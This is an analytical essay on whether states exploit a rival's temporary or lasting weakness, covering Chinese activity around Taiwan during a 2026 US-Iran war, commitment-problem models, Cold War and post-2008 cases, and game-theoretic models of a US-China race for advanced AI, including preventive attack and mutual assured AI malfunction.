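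Chinese navy ships followed the opposite pattern. They averaged 6.4 a day in October, the lowest figure of the year, and 7.67 in November, the highest. An analyst could conclude from the coast guard figures alone that China exploited the carrier's absence, or from the navy figures alone that it waited for the carrier to return. The Shenzhen meeting and Taiwan's local elections, held on the 28th, also took place in November. The ministry reported no official ships from 22 to 26 November and no aircraft on election day, perhaps because Beijing did not want to help candidates who campaign against it.

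A carrier also probably wouldn't have stopped these patrols. American carriers don't normally confront Chinese coast guard ships, and China had been patrolling around Kinmen for years while a carrier was in the region. The better explanation for the increase is probably a change in Chinese policy towards Taiwan that would have happened without the war, though American distraction may have made the change easier.

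China also pressured American allies. A Chinese destroyer held a live-fire exercise off Okinotori, Japan's southernmost island, in July, and Chinese forces held drills in August near Scarborough Shoal, which the Philippines also claims. Bryan Clark, a former navy submariner at the Hudson Institute think tank, told the Associated Press that Beijing was using the carrier's absence to persuade neighbours that the United States could no longer guarantee their security. That would be opportunism aimed at allies' beliefs, and Mercer's theory that a retreat does more damage among friends than among enemies suggests it could work. But without counts of earlier drills in these places, nobody can say whether China was drilling there more than usual.

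There is clearer evidence of bargaining linkage. Washington shelved a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan before Trump's summit in Beijing. According to Newsbeast, a Chinese official warned that approving it would "seriously undermine" further visits that year. A senior Taiwanese security official interpreted the lull in Chinese flights as an offer to behave peacefully if arms sales ended. Collin Koh, a military analyst in Singapore, also saw fewer flights as a natural response to delayed sales. If they are right, Beijing was using restraint to pursue its aims in Taiwan, and the United States had more reason to accept the offer because it had fewer missiles to spare. However, there is no public record of an agreed exchange, and a shortage of American weapons would delay deliveries to Taiwan anyway.

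### Do depleted stocks invite an attack?

Analysts who agree that the United States has used too many missiles disagree about whether this makes a war over Taiwan more likely. Brookings' *Do low munitions inventories invite aggression?* argues that it probably does not. There is no known minimum stockpile below which deterrence fails, because nobody knows how long a war would last or how many missiles would hit their targets. An attempted invasion might fail within a week, while a blockade could last for months with less intense fighting.

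The article lists four uncertainties that it ranks above inventories. The first strike might be more or less successful than planned, and either side could lose the satellites, cables and radars that guide its weapons. The war could spread or become nuclear. Economic damage could force either side to stop, for example if the United States cut off China's oil or China embargoed minerals and drug ingredients. An attacker would have to gamble on all four at once. Brookings' *Why lower munitions stocks won’t undercut deterrence of China* reaches the same conclusion about Taiwan.

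This is a good argument against the idea that depleted missile stocks will trigger a war, but a Chinese planner who puts the chance of a successful invasion between 20% and 60% can still raise the whole range on learning that American bases have fewer interceptors. If there is no particular stock level at which deterrence fails, every missile fired at Iran may weaken it a little. The argument is also about a deliberate great-power war, and is much less reassuring about a patrol or a partial blockade.

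American officials gave the *Wall Street Journal* a more worrying assessment in August. *Iran war depletes US military stockpiles, limiting global deterrence* (Gungor, 2026) reports their judgement that the United States could not fully carry out its plans to defend Taiwan if it had to soon. They added that moving air defences out of Japan, South Korea and Germany had created "soft spots" that could take years to fill. The White House and the Pentagon denied any shortage. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, has called the stocks "great" but, according to the IISS, has also acknowledged that some will take years to rebuild.

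Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel, warned in July that continuing to strike Iran at the current rate would create "a new, higher level of risk" in the Indo-Pacific (Winkie, *Iran war heats up while US weapon stocks remain depleted*). *The U.S. Munitions Crisis*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, adds that a rival might decide it could exhaust American stocks as Iran had done. That would make a long war more attractive to China, which has far more missiles and factories than Iran.

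All these people have interests in the argument. Officers responsible for the Pacific want their ships back, advocates of higher military spending benefit from talk of a crisis, and an administration fighting an unpopular war has reason to deny that there is one. None of them cites evidence that Chinese leaders have changed their assessment of Taiwan because of American stockpiles.

The type of weapon matters more than the overall total. The American Conservative's *The Real Munitions Shortage Transcends the Iran War* notes that the United States still has tens of thousands of guided bombs and could go on bombing Iran for months, but it finds the shortage of missile interceptors more worrying. Aircraft have to get close to their targets to drop these bombs, which they can do over Iran because American strikes have damaged its air defences. China's defences are intact, so long-range missiles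 and interceptors would matter most there, and both are in short supply. The most recent CSIS assessment, Park's *Munition Inventories* (2026), finds some stocks in good shape and a few "critically short".

Bradley Bowman of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, told CBN News that it was good for deterrence that China had seen American "willingness to throw punches", because Beijing would now think the United States more likely to fight for Taiwan. But he said China would also conclude that American forces could not fight for as long after using 40% to 60% of the relevant munitions. In terms of the Norland example, the war may have raised both *q*, the chance that the defender fights, and *w*, the chance that the attacker wins if the defender fights, though nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows which rose more.

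Some effects will also last longer than others. The carrier is back, although Clark expects fewer carriers at sea over the next few years because so many will need repairs. The missile shortage will probably continue into the late 2020s. If the Chinese government wanted to exploit the shortage, it did not have to act in 2026, when its high command was in disarray. It might do better to wait for new commanders, although waiting too long would give American factories time to make up the shortage.

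### Russia and North Korea

Russia had invaded Ukraine four years before the Iran war, and its missile attacks there continued. Shortages of American interceptors sharply limited what Western governments could send to Ukraine, according to Gungor's summary of the *Journal* report. The Iran war therefore helped Russia by diverting weapons, whether or not Russian leaders changed their plans. This is a clear case of diversion across theatres but not of opportunistic aggression, since Russia was already at war.

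The United States made the best-documented changes in Korea. In August Trump announced a reduction in joint exercises with South Korea, and a week later Washington cancelled an amphibious landing drill planned for September, citing the demands of the Iran war. Trump was also seeking a meeting with Kim Jong Un, North Korea's leader. Lee had said in March that South Korea's own forces were enough to deter the North. Judging whether Kim exploited the reduced exercises would require comparing the North's missile tests and border incidents in 2026 with those of earlier years, and considering how the prospect of a summit may have affected his behaviour.

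### Evidence that would change the verdict

So far, the Taiwanese counts are modest evidence against a large, immediate rise in Chinese pressure when American forces leave. They don't rule out a smaller effect at sea or a later one.

As with the Cold War overlaps, the strongest evidence would be an internal Chinese document showing that Beijing brought an operation forward because American forces were elsewhere. A document from early 2026 that recommended waiting for the purge to end, or for the arms package to lapse, would suggest that Beijing saw an opening but had better reasons to hold back. Such documents may stay secret for decades, so researchers will have to rely mostly on public data from the next few years.

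A longer record of official ships would help show whether China was taking advantage of American absences, particularly if it identified each vessel and its location. The case for opportunism would be much stronger if patrols rose whenever American ships left the region and fell when they returned, over several deployments and not only in the autumn of 2026. If patrols stayed high after the American ships had returned, a lasting change in Chinese policy would be the better explanation.

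Later events could also help distinguish between the rival explanations. If diplomacy kept the flights down, they should rise soon after Washington approves a large arms sale or the leaders stop meeting. If the purge kept them down, they should recover as Xi appoints new commanders, regardless of relations between Washington and Beijing. If China blockaded Taiwan or seized an outlying island before American missile stocks had recovered, the quiet of early 2026 would look more like preparation than restraint, though analysts would still need evidence of why Chinese planners chose that moment.

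## Earlier rivalries in which one side thought the other was weakening

Replacing the missiles used against Iran should take American factories no more than several years, so the shortage gives China at most a brief opening. Governments also have to judge slower changes, such as whether a rival's economy or technology will be weaker in ten years than it is now. The right response to a rival in lasting decline may be the opposite of the right response to one that is only short of missiles.

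### Why a weakening state might attack first

A state that expects to grow weaker may prefer to fight now, even when both sides would do better by dividing what they are quarrelling over. Political scientists call the obstacle to such a deal a commitment problem. The rising state would have to promise not to use its future strength to demand more, and no court or police force can hold it to that promise.

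Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, pointed out that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not expect an invasion. This can happen without either side misjudging the other, since both may agree about who is rising and how fast.

Suppose Norland and Vesk share a gas field that yields 100 a year. A war would permanently cut the yield to 80, all of which would go to the winner. Norland has a 70% chance of winning today, but Vesk is building a fleet that will cut this to 40% from next year.

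If Norland fights now, it can expect 70% of 80, or 56 a year. Once the fleet is ready, Vesk can expect 60% of 80, or 48 a year, from a war, so it will accept no less than 48 in peace. That leaves Norland with at most 52, so it does better by attacking this year.

The war is still wasteful, because Vesk would get only 24 a year from fighting now and a permanent split of 60 for Norland and 40 for Vesk would leave both better off. Vesk would promise to accept this split, but Norland has no reason to believe it, since Vesk could get 48 by fighting next year. Even if Vesk handed over the whole 100 this year, Norland would gain 44 once compared with attacking now, then lose 4 every year. It would still attack if it valued next year's income at more than about 92% of this year's.

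Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derived a simple rule for such cases. If war destroys a share *d* of the good, a patient state attacks when

fall in its chance of winning × (1 − *d*) > *d*

With *d* at 20%, the fall has to exceed 25 percentage points and come quickly. If Vesk's fleet took twenty years to build, Vesk could pay Norland generously in the meantime.

| Norland's chance of winning from next year | Least Vesk would then accept | Most Norland could keep in peace | Does Norland attack now, for 56? |
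|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 48 | 52 | Yes |
| 50% | 40 | 60 | No |
| 70% (no change) | 24 | 76 | No |
| 85% | 12 | 88 | No |

Fearon noted that one way out is for the rising state to give up some of the sources of its new strength. In classical European diplomacy, a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too.

### Watching a rival decline

In the bottom row of the table, Vesk is declining. Norland can keep up to 88 a year without a war, and even a war would be worth more to it next year (68) than today (56), so it gains by waiting. Vesk may have a motive to attack, but only if its chance of winning is about to fall from 30% to below 5%.

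A state that learns of a lasting setback to its rival has less reason to strike and more reason to worry that the rival will. Fearon described another danger, that a state that others wrongly think is weakening may fight to show them it is still strong.

A state has less reason to wait when its rival's weakness looks temporary. Suppose Vesk already has its fleet, but half the ships are in dock until next year. Norland's chance of winning is 70% now and will be 40% when those ships return, as in the top row. A rival's brief weakness creates the same temptation to attack now as a rival's rise, because in both cases the other state will never be stronger relative to its rival than it is today.

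Powell also identified a motive for war that doesn't depend on a change in strength. Arming against a rival year after year is expensive, and a war might end the expense. If Norland had to spend 25 a year to guard the 76 it keeps when nothing changes, peace would be worth only 51, and it would rather fight for 56.

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera used the term "window of opportunity" for a fading chance to attack and "window of vulnerability" for a growing exposure to attack. He argued that governments often exaggerate both. In *The Origins of Major War*, Dale Copeland argued that decline is the main cause of the largest wars. In his account, the typical instigator is a leading military power that believes its decline will be deep and unavoidable, such as Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared Russia's growth.

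Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, cite Germany and Japan in the Second World War as weak but rising states that went to war when Fearon's and Powell's models predict that they would have waited. Copeland, however, counts Germany as a state that feared long-run decline against the Soviet Union. Such disagreements make the theory hard to test, because a state can be rising against one rival and declining against another. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* extends the commitment problem to attacks on a state close to building superintelligent AI.

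### American talk of preventive war, 1945–1950

Only the United States had nuclear weapons from 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. American officials knew this advantage would not last, so the theory implies that they had a motive for preventive attack, which means using force now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later.

Some American officials did recommend preventive war. In 1947 the board set up to evaluate the atomic tests at Bikini reported that the United States must be ready to attack before an enemy could do serious damage (Gentile, 2000, *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*). The Joint Chiefs of Staff marked the relevant paragraphs for Truman's attention and did not try to discredit them. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the country should pay "even the price of instituting a war to compel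 cooperation for peace". Soon afterwards General Orvil Anderson, head of the Air War College, recommended a preventive war in an interview, and the air force chief removed him.

Truman wrote in his memoirs that "you don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace", but Gentile warns that Truman projected ideas about deterrence from after 1950 onto an earlier period, when planners thought mainly about winning. Records from the time are better evidence. NSC 68, a strategy paper of April 1950, considered attacking first and rejected it, partly because atomic bombing alone would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender.

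The military had reached a similar conclusion. According to Holloway, a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs found in May 1949 that dropping atomic bombs on seventy Soviet cities would not be enough to win a war. The committee expected the bombing to destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry, but thought it might also unite the population against the United States. Meanwhile, the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe.

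Powell's rule helps explain the restraint. If a war would destroy half of what the two sides were competing for, the chance of winning would have to fall by more than 100 percentage points to justify it, which is impossible. An American who expected to lose Western Europe in the fighting had no reason to attack on these grounds, however fast the Soviet arsenal was growing. But the advocates' reasoning doesn't closely match Fearon's theory, because they mostly feared an atomic Pearl Harbor rather than a worse peacetime bargain.

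The United States responded by speeding up its arms programme without escalating to war. In January 1950 Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead, mainly because of the Soviet test. The much larger rearmament that NSC 68 recommended went ahead only after North Korea invaded the South, so the loss of the nuclear monopoly doesn't explain all of it. Historians can be fairly sure that preventive war never became policy, since the main American records are open. Eisenhower raised the idea again in 1953, and his government had formally ruled it out by early 1955.

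### The bomber and missile gaps, 1955–1961

In the second half of the 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was overtaking them. They were wrong about how many bombers and missiles the Soviets had, but their fear had some basis. The encyclopedia article *Arms Control* dates the first Soviet aircraft able to bomb the United States to 1954 and the first test of an intercontinental missile to 1957.

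At a Moscow air show in 1955, the Soviet air force apparently flew the same few new bombers past foreign guests more than once. American intelligence soon forecast that the Soviet Union would have several hundred heavy bombers within a few years. Congress gave the US air force about $900 million more than Eisenhower had requested, much of it for bombers. Photographs from U-2 spy planes, which began flying over Soviet territory in 1956, then undermined the forecast. The Soviet Union built fewer than 200 heavy bombers.

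The missile gap followed the same course on a larger scale. A December 1957 American estimate allowed for as many as 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s, and Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Eisenhower doubted the gap existed but could not explain why without revealing the U-2 flights, which had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. By September 1961, American intelligence, which now also had satellite photographs, put the number of Soviet launchers at 10 to 25.

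The United States again responded by speeding up its arms build-up. Eisenhower accelerated missile programmes, kept more bombers on alert, and arranged to station medium-range missiles in Britain, Italy and Turkey. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that the gap did not exist, yet in March Kennedy asked Congress for more missile submarines and more capacity to build land-based missiles. The government eventually settled on 1,000 of the new Minuteman missiles, long after the officials involved knew there was no gap.

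The mistaken belief explains the build-up's acceleration better than its size. *In Search of Superiority* (Njolstad, 1994) concludes that the United States sought nuclear superiority throughout the Cold War. If this is right, it would have built a large missile force anyway, though perhaps more slowly. Kennedy's campaign promises and rivalry between the armed services also encouraged a large build-up. We can be confident that the scare added money and urgency in 1956 and 1958, but much less confident about how many of the 1,000 missiles it accounts for.

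The events after the missile gap disappeared are more relevant to a rival's setback. In the autumn of 1961, during the Berlin crisis, American leaders learned that the Soviet Union was far weaker than they had thought. Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser, sent Kennedy's military adviser a study of how a small surprise attack might destroy the Soviet nuclear force. Kennedy asked questions about a first strike but did not order one. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) argues that no American president facing a real prospect of nuclear war has thought dominance achievable or safe. The paper opposes the current American nuclear build-up, but Kennedy's decision is consistent with that claim about presidents.

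In October 1961 the US deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, said publicly that American forces could do at least as much damage after a Soviet surprise attack as the Soviet Union could do by striking first. This exposed Khrushchev's bluff about Soviet nuclear strength. The following year Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba, partly to make up for his shortage of long-range ones, though historians disagree about how much this mattered compared with protecting Cuba from invasion. The Soviet Union, whose weakness had become public, took a greater risk than the United States, which kept building weapons after discovering that weakness.

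### China after the 2008 financial crisis

Of the three cases, China after 2008 most closely matches a state watching a rival decline. For two decades Chinese leaders had followed Deng Xiaoping's advice to hide their capabilities and bide their time, much as the theory suggests a rising state should. In September 2008 the American bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, and the United States entered its worst recession since the 1930s.

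Doshi (2021), in *The long game*, argues that Chinese strategy depends mainly on how strong and how threatening Beijing thinks the United States is. He says that China quietly worked to weaken American power over it from 1989 to 2008, and that the 2008 financial crisis then persuaded Chinese leaders that the United States was in decline. They turned to building a regional order of their own through infrastructure lending, new institutions and forces able to operate further from home. Doshi, who later worked on China in the Biden White House, draws on a large collection of Communist Party documents, including memoirs and officials' daily records. A 2009 speech to China's ambassadors by Hu Jintao, then China's leader, is among his best evidence. Hu spoke of "a major change in the balance of international forces" and said that China should now "actively accomplish something", according to the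 Council on Foreign Relations' *A Review of Rush Doshi's "The Long Game"*.

Johnston's *How New and Assertive Is China's New Assertiveness?* (2013) argued that many Western commentators at the time had exaggerated the change in China's behaviour. He examined seven episodes from late 2009 and 2010 and found a clear hardening only over the South China Sea. When Barack Obama met the Dalai Lama in February 2010, for example, the Chinese foreign ministry complained of "serious" interference, a milder word than the "crude" it had used in 2007. A widely repeated story that Chinese officials had called the South China Sea a "core interest" like Taiwan came from one anonymous source, and an American official who was at the meeting with them denied it.

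Johnston also doubted that China had ordered an embargo on rare earths, metals used in electronics, during a quarrel with Japan in September 2010. He compared Japanese imports of six categories of rare earths through four ports, which gives 24 figures a month. Between September and October, 17% of these figures rose, when a strict embargo should have stopped all the imports. Many of the other figures fell, so the data don't rule out a loosely enforced embargo.

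Johnston and Doshi are partly measuring different things. Johnston defined assertiveness as diplomacy that explicitly threatens harsher consequences than before. *Debating China's Assertiveness* (2014), a published reply, calls this definition too narrow. A country could spend years building aircraft carriers and setting up a development bank without making any new threats. Doshi's claim is mostly about such projects, and a study that ends in 2010 would miss most of them.

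They disagree more directly about what Chinese leaders believed. Johnston found no evidence that Hu and the others in charge of foreign policy had accepted that a major shift in power had occurred. He relied partly on interviews in Beijing, and noted that the leadership authorised an essay in December 2010 reaffirming Deng's cautious approach. Hu's speech to the ambassadors is evidence against Johnston's view, although leaders often use such phrases to summarise a compromise.

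The 2008 financial crisis came too late to have started the change in China's behaviour in the South China Sea. Chubb tracked that behaviour from 1970 to 2015 and dates the latest turning point to 2007, a year before Lehman collapsed. He traces it to decisions in the late 1990s, including one to build a fleet of long-range patrol ships. In E-International Relations' *Continuity and Change*, he describes the earlier surges that began in 1973, 1987 and 1992 as largely opportunistic responses to favourable circumstances. China has therefore exploited openings before, but the best-documented hardening around 2008 does not seem to have been opportunistic.

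China's own growth is another possible cause. Its economy was about a third the size of the American one in 2008 and, by Doshi's figures, had reached 60% by 2014. With that much more money, the government might have built carriers and lent abroad regardless of how it viewed the American financial crisis. Doshi's documents make it likely that perceived American decline encouraged some acceleration, but nobody has separated its effect from the effects of growth or Xi Jinping's arrival in 2012. The evidence that perceived decline caused escalation is weak.

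Chinese views about how long American weakness would last also changed. In a 2009 essay quoted in Doshi's *Great Changes Unseen in a Century* (2021), Yuan Peng, an influential analyst at a state security think tank, wrote that the United States faced grave challenges for the first time as the dominant power. But Chinese commentators still expected it to remain the only superpower, and Yuan's phrase about great changes largely disappeared until 2017. After Britain's vote to leave the European Union and Trump's election, Xi adopted the phrase and called the trend towards a more even balance of power irreversible.

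A leader who believes a rival is weakening has little reason to hurry into a war. But Doshi reads a 2019 Chinese government paper as warning that the United States might resist China's rise harder as American decline became obvious. If Chinese leaders take that warning seriously, they may arm faster because they think the United States is weakening, without intending to attack it.

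## Models and exercises on a rival's setback in an AI race

Many strategists describe the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, as a race with a prize for the winner. If coming second is worth much less than coming first, a state that learns its rival has suffered a setback might slow down or speed up. Such a race has no precedent, so most work on how a state would respond consists of mathematical models and role-playing exercises.

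### A simple contest

Suppose Norland and Vesk compete for a prize worth *V*. Each chooses how much to spend, and Norland is *a* times as productive. If Norland spends *x* and Vesk spends *y*, Norland's chance of winning is *ax*/(*ax* + *y*). Each state goes on spending until another unit of money would add less than a unit to its expected winnings. Both then spend the same amount:

*aV*/(1 + *a*)²

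If the prize is worth 100, this gives:

| Norland's advantage, *a* | Each state spends | Norland's chance of winning | Vesk's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (level) | 25 | 50% | 25 |
| 3 | 19 | 75% | 6 |
| 9 | 9 | 90% | 1 |

Spending is highest when Norland and Vesk are level, because a little more effort could then decide the result. When Norland has a ninefold advantage, it will probably win anyway, so neither side gains much by spending more.

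The effect of a setback therefore depends on who suffers it. If Norland loses a key supplier and its advantage falls from nine to three, both states double their spending. If Vesk loses one instead and Norland's advantage grows from three to nine, both halve their spending. A setback to Norland that left Vesk three times as productive would reverse the middle row, and spending would stay at 19.

It is hard to say which row describes the United States and China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times China's compute, the processing power used to train and run AI, but leads by only a few months in research. If compute decides the race, the bottom row fits better, and an American loss of compute would speed up both countries. If research decides it, they are near the top row, and a setback to either would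 slow both.

### Where the contest can mislead

The contest assumes that a loser forfeits only what it spent, but a government that expects the winner to dominate it has more at stake. Suppose a setback to Vesk raises Norland's advantage from three to nine and convinces Vesk that Norland would use AGI to subjugate it, tripling the value Vesk places on winning. Vesk's spending then rises from 19 to 56, whereas without that fear it would have fallen to 9. Norland's spending stays at 19.

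Progress may also be hidden. Suppose Norland's advantage falls from nine to three but Vesk doesn't find out. Vesk goes on spending 9, while Norland, which knows the truth, raises its spending only to about 14. Norland's chance of winning is then 83%, compared with 75% if Vesk had known. A leader therefore has good reason to conceal a setback, which gives its rival reason to doubt reports that all is well.

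Governments may not control the spending either. American AI companies race each other as well as China's, and bad news from a Chinese laboratory does not reduce the competition among them. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, acknowledge that companies currently seem more motivated than the US government to build powerful AI. But they cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. If an American company speeds up to beat a domestic competitor, Chinese officials could therefore see it as the US government trying to win the race.

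### Race models in which speed costs safety

In the contest, unlike in most AI race models, competitors do not choose how much care to take. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman wrote the founding model, in which competing teams can move faster by taking fewer precautions.

A two-state version shows what a setback does. Each unit of care costs a unit of speed, and the level of care, *s*, is also the probability of avoiding a disaster. Norland leads by Δ. Vesk gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if Norland wins safely, and nothing in a disaster, so *e* measures the enmity between them. If Vesk lets Norland win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). To overtake Norland, it would have to reduce its own care to just below *s* − Δ, and that is also roughly what it could expect to get. Vesk holds back as long as Norland's care is no more than

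*s* = Δ/*e*

If the two are complete enemies (*e* = 1) and Norland leads by 0.6, Norland can take enough care to have a 60% chance of avoiding disaster. A setback that cuts its lead to 0.2 reduces that chance to 20%. With half as much enmity, Norland can take full care before the setback and enough for a 40% chance after it. A setback to the leader makes the leader take more risks here, whereas in the contest it makes both states spend more.

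Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe later modelled races of this kind between states. Their paper, *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), explains its focus on states by citing American and Chinese policies meant to secure a lead in advanced semiconductors.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, built a simpler model for RAND, an American research institute. Two identical countries each choose a normal pace or an accelerated one. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by *c*, which represents dangers such as losing control of the system. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates still has a chance *x* of coming first.

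With *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 25%, a country that accelerates alone raises its chance of coming first from 50% to 75%, which is worth 0.25 × (10 − 2) = 2. If *c* is less than 2, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If *c* is more than 2, each prefers the normal pace as long as it trusts the other to keep to it.

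Neither country leads in this model, so it can't show the effect of a setback without an added lead. The next table assumes that acceleration triples a country's odds of coming first, which matches the 25% above, and that *c* is 1.5.

| Odds at normal pace | Leader's gain from accelerating alone | Laggard's gain from accelerating alone | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 2.0 | 2.0 | Both accelerate |
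| 3 to 1 | 1.2 | 2.0 | Both accelerate |
| 9 to 1 | 0.5 | 1.2 | Mutual restraint is possible |

When the leader is ahead 3 to 1, it would rather hold back, but the laggard is as tempted to accelerate as when the two were level. Once the laggard accelerates, both countries suffer the shared harm whatever the leader does, so the leader accelerates too. A moderate setback to one side therefore doesn't stop this race, and a large one does so only if the two countries trust each other.

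Abraham and colleagues also let the race run over many rounds. Each round ends without AGI with probability *p*, and countries earn ordinary returns from the AI they already have. A country earns *C* a round if both keep to the normal pace and *F* if it accelerates alone. Restraint is stable if

((1 − *p*)/*p*) × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *C* − *F*

With the same numbers and the countries level again, the bracket equals 0.5. If there is a 90% chance that AGI is at least another round away, the normal pace must yield only about 0.06 more per round than acceleration does. If the chance is 50%, it must yield 0.5 more per round. A setback that makes AGI seem further off for everybody should therefore make restraint easier.

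In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states, one of which starts ahead. Each can race, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. When the two are nearly level and fear catastrophe less than defeat, both race. When the gap is wider, the leader may pause because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance of overtaking a cautious leader. If both fear catastrophe enough, both pause.

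This need not contradict the contest model, in which a laggard that falls further behind reduces its effort, because the two models measure different things. A laggard could cut its budget and still take more risks with what remains, for example by releasing a system before testing it. A government watching only its rival's spending would miss the increased risk-taking, which is the more dangerous change.

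Roussel and colleagues conclude that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be made safe. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, also argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state.

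The authors of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) are much less hopeful. For comparison, they work out when a nuclear first strike would be worthwhile. Let *V* be the gain from a successful strike, *I* its cost, *D* the damage from retaliation and π the chance that the strike disarms the enemy. The strike pays only if *V* exceeds

(*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π

With *I* = 1 and π = 50%, the gain has to exceed 102 if *D* is 100, and 1,002 if *D* is 1,000, so more destructive weapons make the attacker more cautious. In the AGI race model, however, *D* does not affect the decision, because waiting does not reduce the chance that a rival causes the disaster. A worse potential catastrophe therefore gives states no added reason to slow down.

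The disagreement is mainly about whether one state's caution makes everyone safer. Roussel and colleagues assume it does if the cautious state wins, which is why the leader in their model sometimes pauses. Engineers and safety researchers are better placed than game theorists to judge that assumption.

Changing the available moves can matter just as much. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND model, Root (2026) lets the United States and China sabotage each other. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but both choose sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and finds that each makes the competition worse, whereas Abraham and colleagues found that repetition could help. Conditions for cooperation appear only after Root adds growing dangers to both sides, such as misuse or loss of control.

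### Would a state attack to win or stop the race?

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, considered three ways an AGI race could lead to preventive war. They judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They thought a state was more likely to start such a war to preserve its own AGI monopoly than to stop a rival from gaining one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, makes the same comparison for preventive attacks, a broader category that includes limited attacks that do not lead to war.

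If they are right about monopolies, the dangerous moment is when a laggard catches up. Suppose Norland has AGI and Vesk does not. A setback to Vesk prolongs the monopoly, so Norland can wait, but a setback to Norland or a sudden recovery by Vesk shortens it and gives Norland a motive to attack while it still can. The United States did not attack to preserve its nuclear monopoly, which is only one case but supports the judgement that the absolute risk is low.

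According to the final version of the RAND study, as quoted in the newsletter Import AI, an attack is most likely if leaders think that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. The likelihood also depends on how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders already think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Import AI points out that people who persuade officials that AGI will transform the world may also be giving them a reason to attack.

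Whether an attack is worthwhile depends heavily on how much it destroys. By Powell's rule, an attack that destroyed only 2% of what the two sides are competing for would be worthwhile if it prevented a fall of just over two percentage points in the attacker's chance of winning. Secret sabotage of a data centre might destroy that little, but it would also settle less than a war, since the victim could repair the damage and try again.

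Patell and Guest study the attack that Burdette and Demelash think less likely, in which a rival strikes to prevent an American monopoly. They list three things the rival may doubt: that AGI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to get it, and that Washington would use it to threaten the rival's survival. If Chinese leaders judged these to be 50%, 40% and 30% likely, multiplying the probabilities would give a 6% chance of the outcome China fears.

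A setback changes the middle number. If a failed American project lowers it to 20%, the total falls to 3%. If China loses access to chips and the middle number rises to 80%, the total rises to 12%. An American setback could therefore make China accelerate, as in the contest, while giving it less reason to attack. A Chinese setback could do the reverse. Forecasts of whether China would accelerate are thus of little use in predicting whether it would attack, and vice versa.

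Washington could also try to lower the third number by promising restraint, the subject of Patell and Guest's paper. They admit that such promises are hard to believe. An aggressive government could make the same promise and break it once it had AGI. Even an honest government could change its aims after gaining so much power. This is again a commitment problem, but Patell and Guest think a rival with realistic doubts about American abilities and intentions would need less reassurance than one certain that the United States was about to win.

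They also note how much experts disagree about the danger, placing Burdette and Demelash's study at the low end of the range and the work of Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, at the high end.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang thought that fear of sabotage could keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) they proposed mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, modelled on the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. As Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr describe it in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), rivals would respond to any state's aggressive bid for sole control of advanced AI with preventive sabotage. This could escalate from hidden cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, and the expectation of it would deter states from making such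 a bid.

Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack that everyone can see. Under MAIM, a state has to decide how much progress by its rival justifies action, and then act before the rival succeeds, relying on its spies' reports about research inside guarded buildings.

One of the three RAND critics develops these objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that the threat is not credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also doubts that intelligence about the other side's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack. Iran struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States in March 2026, but hitting a few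 sites in small, non-nuclear states is far easier than disabling a superpower's AI industry.

These objections apply most strongly to large, open attacks. A cyberattack that ruins one training run requires neither missiles nor a public justification. But Karl Mueller points out that secret attacks are hard to deter with threats of punishment, because victims may not know who was behind a cyberattack, a killing or an act of sabotage. His essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection for RAND and the University of Pennsylvania.

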